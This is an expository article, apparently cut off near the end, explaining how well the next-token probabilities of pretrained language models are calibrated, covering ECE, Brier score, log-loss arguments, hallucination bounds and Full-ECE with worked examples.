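# How well calibrated are the token probabilities of pretrained language models?

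## What does it mean for a language model's probabilities to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a thousand answers and about 700 of them are right, its probabilities are calibrated at that level. Calibrated probabilities help people decide whether to rely on an answer, check it or discard it, because they give the error rate to expect. Whether a language model's probabilities are calibrated depends on how its developers trained it and on which of its probabilities one examines.

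### How a model produces probabilities

Language models work on tokens, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, put its typical size in the hundreds of thousands. Given a text, the network computes a score, or "logit", for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

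Before the softmax step one can divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature. With z_k for the score of token k, the probability becomes

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 this is the model's own distribution. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. Their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. A high temperature flattens the distribution towards equal shares, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top token. The order of the tokens never changes, so temperature alters a model's confidence without altering its accuracy, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out.

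### Base models and post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In the first, the network learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a document when given its start. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers, by training it on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

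The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its makers released every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering ("midtraining"). The last stage of base training used a set with many long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one. Post-training followed, using example answers, then preferences, and finally reinforcement learning. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the base model has learned from text that resembles an assistant's output, which blurs the line between base and post-trained models a little.

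Comparing a base model with its post-trained version also requires both models, which developers do not always publish. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base version. Both versions are available for some smaller models. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and the developers of all but Qwen3 released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

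### The definition

A model's confidence is the probability that it gives to the answer it rates most likely. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence c, the share that are right is c. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that 0.8 was the correct confidence. It also depends on the set of questions, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this dependence crucial in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The same model could be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on arithmetic, so the claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

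### Reading a probability off a lettered question

The definition is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions, because one token can be the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a prompt that gives the question, then the options labeled with letters, then the word "Answer:". The model's next-token distribution at that point includes a probability for each letter.

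On a four-option question, a model might give a probability of 0.42 to A, 0.14 to B, 0.08 to C and 0.06 to D. These add up to 0.70. The other 0.30 is on tokens that are not options, such as a line break or the word "The". To get a distribution over the options, the evaluator renormalises by dividing each of the four numbers by 0.70, which gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.09. The model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.60. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open models on Spain's medical residency examination, follows this procedure with option numbers in place of letters.

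This division can determine whether a model looks well calibrated. If answers like this one are right 60% of the time, the renormalised confidence is perfectly calibrated, while the raw 0.42 is 18 percentage points too low. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed calibration error both ways for five small post-trained models, on five datasets with five prompt variants each. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment task, where the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising. The differences were largest for prompts that moved probability away from the right kind of token, for instance onto the first word of a written-out argument. The size of the effect may differ in base models, but the arithmetic is the same. Karmakar and Chatterjee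 observe that researchers commonly report both quantities under the same name.

### A reliability diagram and its calibration error

Answers rarely have exactly the same confidence, so an evaluator groups them into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that are correct. The following results for 100 four-option questions are invented. The three bins cover confidences from 0.25 to 1, because the most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25.

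| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.92 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, which here gives three points: (0.40, 0.45), (0.65, 0.60) and (0.92, 0.82). For a perfectly calibrated model, all points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and a point above it means the model is underconfident. This model is slightly underconfident at the first point and overconfident at the other two. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found a mixed pattern in commercial models, which were overconfident on average, more so on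 hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.075.

Confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.68) from average confidence (0.735) would give only 5.5 points, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the higher bins. ECE prevents cancellation between bins, but not within a bin.

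ECE also depends on how it is computed. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Kadavath and colleagues' diagrams include the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, but their ECE counts only the top option, which they say makes the error larger. Chance also produces some gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin of 20 questions, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may therefore reflect the procedure more than the models.

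### What calibration leaves out

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a model gives 25% to every option on four-option questions whose correct answers are placed at random. Any option it picks will be right a quarter of the time, which matches the probability it gave. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a forecaster who always gives 50% to an event that happens half the time. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about whole texts. A distribution that gives every string the same probability has no error on their measure of calibration, even though it requires no knowledge of the language.

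Calibration is separate from accuracy, the share of right answers, and one can worsen as the other improves. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Fitting a single temperature on held-out pictures reduced the deeper network's ECE to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

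Calibration is also different from discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.60 in each of its right answers and 0.55 in each of its wrong ones. A cut-off at 0.58 separates them perfectly, but the model is badly calibrated because its answers at 0.60 are always right and its answers at 0.55 are always wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and Kadavath and colleagues describe it as "indifferent to calibration".

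The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave to each answer being correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model can sort 100 statements, half of them true, into two groups of 50, with 45 true statements in one group and 5 in the other.

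| Probability given to "true" | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for every statement | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 in one group, 0.10 in the other | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 in one group, 0.00 in the other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By ECE, the constant 0.50 beats the forecasts of 1.00 and 0.00, although these separate true from false quite well. The Brier score reverses that order. A line of algebra gives the reason. If statements in a group are true with frequency q and the model gives them probability p, the expected score is

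q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures miscalibration and is zero when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how mixed the group is, and it shrinks only if the model sorts statements into purer groups. In the example, the first term is 0.01, due to overconfidence, and the second is 0.16, due to the model not sorting the statements at all.

The same formula implies that no forecast has a better expected score than the true frequency. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what occurred, is also a proper scoring rule. Base models train on log loss, so there is some reason to expect them to be calibrated.

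An accurate model can still have a poor Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that several with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. The models in that test wrote out their confidence as numbers on request, and these can differ greatly from token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that average written confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token confidence on the same questions. Results about written confidence are therefore weak evidence about the calibration of the next-token distribution.

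### Four things that can be calibrated

A probability is always the probability of some event, and researchers who call a language model calibrated have had four different events in mind.

One way to judge a predicted token is by whether it matches the next token in real text. Liu and colleagues define token-level calibration this way, and they count the probability of every token in the vocabulary because generation samples from the whole distribution, not just the most likely tokens. Calibration in this sense doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model could predict with perfect calibration how often people write down a popular misconception.

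When a model answers with an option letter, its answer is correct if it matches the answer key. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the options appear in the prompt. They would not expect calibrated responses otherwise, because probability would be spread over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

The event can also be a whole answer string. Its probability, the sequence likelihood, is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also computes a version that averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over the answer's tokens. In the example, this average corresponds to 0.9 per token. Averaging makes long and short answers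 comparable, but 0.9 is not the probability that the model produces that answer.

Finally, a probability can apply to the meaning of an answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these strings have probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, their shared meaning has a probability of 0.70. Nobody can list every wording, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling many answers to a question, having another language model reduce each to a short standard form, and counting the results. The share of the most common meaning is the semantic confidence. If semantic confidence is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time. An evaluator who instead used the 0.35 probability of the string "Paris" as the model's confidence would have only half the true rate, and would report that the same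 model is severely underconfident.

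## Why should next-token training produce calibrated probabilities?

Developers train a base model to have a low log loss, which means giving a high probability to the token that comes next, rather than to be calibrated. A textbook argument shows that a perfect model under this objective would be calibrated, but it barely applies to imperfect models. A newer argument covers imperfect models too. If a model were miscalibrated, a simple correction would lower its loss, and good training should already have made that correction.

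### The prediction with the lowest log loss

Suppose that after a certain context the next token is k with true frequency q_k, and the model gives it probability p_k. The model's expected log loss is

L(p) = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k + Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, and so

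Σ_k q_k ln(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ_k q_k (p_k / q_k − 1) ≤ 0.

The expected loss is therefore lowest when p_k = q_k for every token, which Guo and colleagues cite as a standard result. A model that reached this minimum in every context would be calibrated.

No real model reaches the minimum possible loss, because its size and training text are finite and its developers stop training at some point. The excess loss can come from miscalibration, but it can also come from failing to use information that would improve the predictions. For example, a forecaster who always gives the yearly share of rainy days as the chance of rain is calibrated over the year but doesn't distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

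Within a restricted class of models, the one with the lowest log loss can still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In its example, half the cases are "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher.

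### A miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement unused

Suppose a model gives 70% to a large set of answers of which only 60% are right, an example that Nakkiran and colleagues use. If we count each answer simply as right or wrong, the average log loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats,

where the nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms. If the model gave these answers 60%, the loss would be

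−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats.

Changing the model's 70% predictions to 60% would lower its loss by an average of 0.023 nats per answer, without requiring any new information about the questions.

Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a theorem about yes-or-no outcomes. Let f(x) be the probability a model gives to "yes", and let κ be a function that replaces one probability with another, such as 0.70 with 0.60. The model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no κ applied to f(x) lowers the expected log loss. If the model is calibrated, "yes" occurs with frequency v whenever the model gives v, so v is already the best number to give, by the derivation above. If it is not, replacing each v with the frequency of "yes" at that v lowers the loss.

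This condition is called local loss optimality, and it is much weaker than the lowest possible loss. A forecaster who always gives the yearly share of rainy days as the chance of rain satisfies it, because no other fixed number would give better forecasts.

A network cannot compute every possible κ, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual adjustments. These add an amount to the logit that is at most 4 in absolute value and changes no faster than the logit itself. If the best such adjustment lowers the log loss by g nats, the "smooth calibration error" is at most √(g/2). This error is similar to ECE but uses gradually varying weights instead of bins. In the example above, g is 0.0226, so the bound is 0.106, and the actual error is 0.10.

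Because of the square root, the loss reduction available from correcting a calibration error shrinks faster than the error itself. If a model gives 62% where 60% is true, correcting it lowers the loss by less than 0.001 nats. That is about a twenty-seventh of the reduction in the example, although the error is only five times smaller. Removing the last few points of miscalibration therefore barely lowers the loss, so by this argument training should produce approximate calibration.

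The theorem does not show that training finds these corrections, but Błasiok and colleagues give some reasons to think it does. A few extra layers could compute a gradual adjustment, so if this lowered the loss, developers would probably already have built a deeper network. They also conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in many small steps, would find such a simple improvement before the end of training. They call this conjecture informal and speculative, and they have not fully proved that training a deep network yields calibration. Logistic regression fails to give calibrated probabilities because it cannot produce the differently shaped curve that the correction would need.

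Błasiok and colleagues left outcomes with more than two options to later work. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the corresponding equivalence for language models, for any way of sorting a model's outputs into classes, including by meaning. They also have to assume that base training leaves no "easy wins" unused, which they consider plausible because a model can satisfy this assumption without being close to the best possible.

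### Where the argument should fail

The argument needs log loss as the training objective, or another proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Reinforcement learning often uses a different one. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and a model earns one point for each right answer. If it gives A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

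which is highest at p = 1. The model does best by always answering A, so its probability for A rises to 100% while A is still right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly see no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though their theory does not rule it out. Training on example answers usually keeps log loss as the objective, so the argument still applies to that kind of post-training.

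The correction must also be easy for the network to learn. On a multiple-choice question with lettered answers, the network computes the probabilities of all the letters at once and could learn to shrink the largest. The correction is harder to learn when a model writes out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its final answer. To correct its confidence in that answer, the network would have to adjust token probabilities from the first word, before it has worked out what the answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that chain of thought can break calibration even in base models.

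The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Training lowers the average loss over a huge mixture of text, and errors in different parts of it can cancel. Suppose the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 80% of the time on trivia and 60% of the time on law, with equally many of each. The model is calibrated overall, and no adjustment based only on its confidence would help, but it is miscalibrated on both subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. Their argument requires local loss optimality on each test set separately, which they assume holds if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. The argument gives much less support for calibration on unusual kinds of questions.

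The content of the training text also matters, because log loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. We should expect calibrated answers to exam questions if the training text contains similar questions followed by correct answers, but not if those answers are usually wrong.

Finally, calibration depends on the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. When a network sees the same examples many times, its training loss can fall without a matching fall in its loss on new data. This probably explains much of the overconfidence of image classifiers.

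### Why image classifiers are often overconfident

Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through its training on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log loss on test pictures rose even as its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies almost every training picture correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that picture from 0.105 to 0.010 nats. But on a test picture that the network gets wrong, the loss is at least 4.6 nats at a confidence of 0.99, compared with at least 2.3 at 0.90. The network becomes more overconfident even as it becomes more accurate. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, but they found more miscalibration in larger networks and in those with less regularisation (constraints that limit overfitting).

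Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured calibration on both the training set and the test set. They trained an image model for 100 passes over a fixed set of 10,000 synthetic pictures. During roughly the first thousand steps, ECE was below 0.05 on both sets, although more than 20% of test answers were wrong. Then the training and test errors diverged, and the model became overconfident on the test pictures. By the end, ECE was near zero on the training set and close to the test error on the test set. A model that gives nearly 100% probability to every answer would show this pattern, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by the share of answers it gets wrong.

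When Carrell and colleagues gave the same kind of model new images on every pass, its test ECE stayed low. Across several architectures, the difference in ECE between training and test sets was no larger than the difference in error rate. They present this as an empirical pattern with exceptions, and they tested it only on images.

Base models are closer to the case with fresh pictures. As Błasiok and colleagues note, many large language models see their training text only once, so lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new text. By the same reasoning, a model trained many times on the same small corpus should be overconfident.

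### Calibration at a single threshold

Kalai and colleagues use a simpler version of the argument for whole texts. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid strings. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

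δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |,

where p̂(A) is the probability that the model generates a string in A, and p(A) is the share of such strings in the training distribution. One can estimate δ by drawing strings from both sources and comparing how many lie above the threshold.

Now multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to one. The expected log loss becomes

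L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A)).

The loss's slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. Suppose 80% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 70% of training text does. The slope is then 0.10, so a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss. If a network can learn this rescaling and training has settled at a local minimum, δ should be close to zero.

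This is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE, because Kalai and colleagues check a single threshold, while ECE compares probabilities with outcomes at every level of confidence. Suppose the strings above the threshold fall into two groups. The model gives the groups probabilities of 50% and 30%, but their true shares are 30% and 50%. Both totals are 80%, so δ is zero even though each group is off by 20 points. ECE on exam questions also compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are right, whereas δ compares the model's output with its training text. The multiple-choice plots of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reprint are therefore only indirect evidence that δ is small.

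### The errors that calibration implies

A small δ is still enough to prove that some errors must occur. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up half of valid strings from the training distribution and half of errors drawn at random. A program sorts the strings by calling each one valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. If this program is wrong at a rate err_iiv, the rate err at which the model generates errors satisfies

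err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

This holds because 2 · err_iiv is the share of valid text below the threshold plus the fraction of all errors above it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so that fraction is at most the probability that the model generates one of those errors. The share of valid text below the threshold is within δ of the share of the model's output there. Valid strings below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

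The result is most useful for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from anything else in the training text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A program cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is true or false, so err_iiv is large.

How many such facts will a model face? A classic estimate due to Alan Turing uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If we remove one example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly this share. It is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. Kalai and colleagues call it the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with N training examples and at least 99% probability

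err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear once, so they expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the formula gives about 18%. With one million it gives only about 8%, so the round figure holds only for very large datasets.

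The errors must occur on facts that never appeared in the training data, and the number of facts that appeared only once indicates how many of these there are. A model could memorise all the facts that appeared once. A calibrated model cannot avoid the errors by declining to answer, because it has to answer about as often as answers appear in its training text.

The result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem concerns text generated without prompts, and a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus miscalibration and some small terms. Their example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where and why. People do write such sentences, so a good predictor should give some probability to many of them,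 but almost any particular one it generates will be false. If half of these sentences in the training data appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of those it generates.

The theorem requires calibration over pieces of information, and calibrated token probabilities are not enough. Kalai and Vempala point out that old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated at the token level. False statements were not a major problem for these models because they mostly generated gibberish.

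### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala state that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because it applies to calibrated models and post-training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements. If its training text gives that reply only 10% of the time, δ is 0.90 and the formula's lower bound on errors disappears. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. That conclusion is too broad if "hallucinations" means all false statements, because the theorem covers only certain kinds of facts.

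Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for hallucinations about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Base models do make such errors, but they must have other causes, such as a network too small to store all the titles.

A separate argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable truth function on every input. The result does not depend on calibration and gives no error rate. It also does not rule out a system that avoids hallucinating by declining to answer, if "I don't know" does not count as a hallucination.

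Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the trade-off between calibration and hallucination. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples, as few as 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. Some experiments used fine-tuned language models, but every experiment used a small, artificial set of facts, so the size of the effect in a large base model is unknown.

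Not every form of miscalibration prevents hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, hallucination depends on the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. A calibrated model must have some innovation if its training data are incomplete, but a badly calibrated model may have it too, and with high probability any model that has it also hallucinates. A model that only repeats its training examples avoids hallucination but never produces anything new.

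Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework defines truth narrowly. A fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that can infer new truths from what it has read, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate for those inferences.

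## Are next-token distributions calibrated on text the model has not seen?

The few published measurements suggest that base models' probabilities for the most likely next token are fairly well calibrated on ordinary text. There is much less evidence about the rest of the distribution, especially the many thousands of tokens with very small probabilities. Base models are poor at reproducing the variety of words that people offer as continuations, but a model can be calibrated without matching that variety.

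### The most likely next token

To test calibration on the top token, an evaluator checks whether the token that the model rates most likely at a given position in a text is the one that follows. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for Pythia, a family of open base models trained on the Pile, a large English corpus. They used 100,000 samples from the Pile's development and test sets. All eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference.

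Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. Accuracy and calibration both improved very early. After that, accuracy kept rising while ECE stayed low. This fits the argument from local loss optimality, under which a model can be calibrated long before it predicts text well.

In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared the word each model rated most likely with the actual next word in 55 short English passages from news, fiction, science and other sources. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI base model, and 0.07 for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

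These results cover a narrow range of text. The Pile's test set comes from the same sources as its training set, and pooling them allows errors in one source to cancel errors in another. When Zhu and colleagues tested only the first token of entity names in Wikipedia text, calibration depended much more on model size. Wikipedia is also part of the Pile, so the models had probably seen many of those passages.

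ECE on the top token also ignores how the model distributes probability among the other tokens. Suppose that after "She put the cup on the", a model gives "table" a probability of 0.40. The other 0.60 could be on "counter", "shelf" and "floor", or on random fragments of other languages, and the ECE would be the same. In the second case, sampling the next token would produce nonsense 60% of the time.

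### Counting every token in the vocabulary

One way to test the whole distribution is class-wise ECE, which makes a separate reliability diagram for each token and averages the errors. It works for sorting images into ten classes but not for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in a test set of 5,000 sentences and found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared between one and ten times. Five occurrences are too few to estimate a reliability diagram. These 71% of tokens make up a much smaller share of the text, but class-wise ECE gives each of them the same weight as the most common word.

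Liu and colleagues' alternative, Full-ECE, puts all tokens into one diagram. At every position in the test text, the evaluator takes the probability of every token in the vocabulary and sorts these probabilities into bins. For each bin, the evaluator then computes two totals. One is the sum of all the probabilities in the bin, which is the number of true tokens the model expects there. The other is the number of positions at which the token that actually came next had a probability in that bin. With N positions in the text,

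Full-ECE = (1/N) Σ_bins | predicted total − number of true tokens |.

Their formula also contains the number of entries in each bin, but this cancels. The invented results below are for 1,000 positions, with the bins merged into four ranges.

| Probability of the token | Predicted total | True tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 310 | 340 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 240 | 235 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
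| 0.9 to 1 | 250 | 235 | 15 |

The gaps add up to 60, so Full-ECE is 0.06. Both columns of totals must add up to 1,000, so any probability missing from one range is surplus in another. Full-ECE therefore counts each misplaced unit twice, and only 3% of the probability in this example is in the wrong range. The model is overconfident here because unlikely tokens occur more often than it predicts.

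Full-ECE is more stable than class-wise ECE when the number of bins changes. Liu and colleagues computed both for two models, using seven bin counts from 5 to 500. Full-ECE varied by about 8% of its average, and class-wise ECE by 41% to 45%.

They then computed Full-ECE with ten bins at successive stages in the training of Baichuan-2 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Baichuan, and found that it fell steadily. They graph the results without stating the values, so the results support a trend but not a particular level of calibration. They also present the decline as evidence that Full-ECE is a good measure, arguing that a good measure should improve as a model does, so the decline can't also be independent evidence that calibration improved.

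Ten equal-width bins also put nearly all of the vocabulary in one bin. At any position, at most nine tokens can have a probability above 0.1, because the total is 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least 99,991 fall in the lowest bin, which groups tokens with a probability of 0.05 with tokens with a probability of one in ten million. Errors within this bin can cancel. For example, if the model's probabilities in the bin add up to 310 across all positions, 200 might be on tokens above 0.001 and 110 on tokens below it. If the true next token is in the upper group 250 times and in the lower group 60 times, the totals match, although the model gives the least likely tokens almost twice the probability they should have. Using 500 bins barely helps, since at least 99,501 tokens still share the lowest one. An evaluator would need bins that are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, such as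 0.0001 to 0.001 and 0.001 to 0.01.

Liu and colleagues' definition of Full-ECE weights the bins differently from the formula they give for computing it. In the definition, the evaluator samples one token from the model, treats its probability as the confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The lowest range in the table would then contribute about 0.0000001, instead of 0.03 under the formula, because the average probability and the frequency of a token there are both only a few in a million. The definition would almost ignore rare tokens, so it matters that evaluators use the formula.

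### How much log loss a correction saves

An evaluator can also measure calibration without bins, by fitting a correction to a model's probabilities and seeing how much it reduces log loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports this test for public base models, with corrections to the full next-token distribution. The corrections reduced loss by between 0.0004% and 0.044% for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and by between 0.011% and 0.022% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

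These reductions in loss are tiny. For a model with a log loss of 2 nats per token, 0.044% is about 0.0009 nats, roughly the reduction from changing a forecast of 62% to 60% when 60% is correct. This result is probably the best available support for the assumption that base training already makes all the easy improvements, at least for single tokens.

The saving did not shrink with size in the Pythia family, where it was largest for the 12-billion-parameter model. That large saving may come from a flaw in the model, because Pythia's developers misspecified the initial parameter values for the two largest models.

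As *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* points out, a small saving gives only a lower bound on the calibration error, since a better correction might save more. Log loss is also insensitive to errors on rare tokens. Suppose a group of tokens should receive 0.1% of the probability and the model gives it 0.2%. Correcting this would save

0.001 ln(0.001/0.002) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.998) ≈ 0.0003 nats,

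or 0.015% of a loss of 2 nats. The model could therefore double the probability of its rarest tokens and still do well on this test.

### Rare tokens

Nobody knows the true probability of a rare English sentence, so researchers cannot check a model's estimate directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. They trained one network on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as the language, which gave them the exact probability of every sequence. They then trained other networks on a million sequences from this language and compared those networks' estimates with the true probabilities on 500,000 new sequences.

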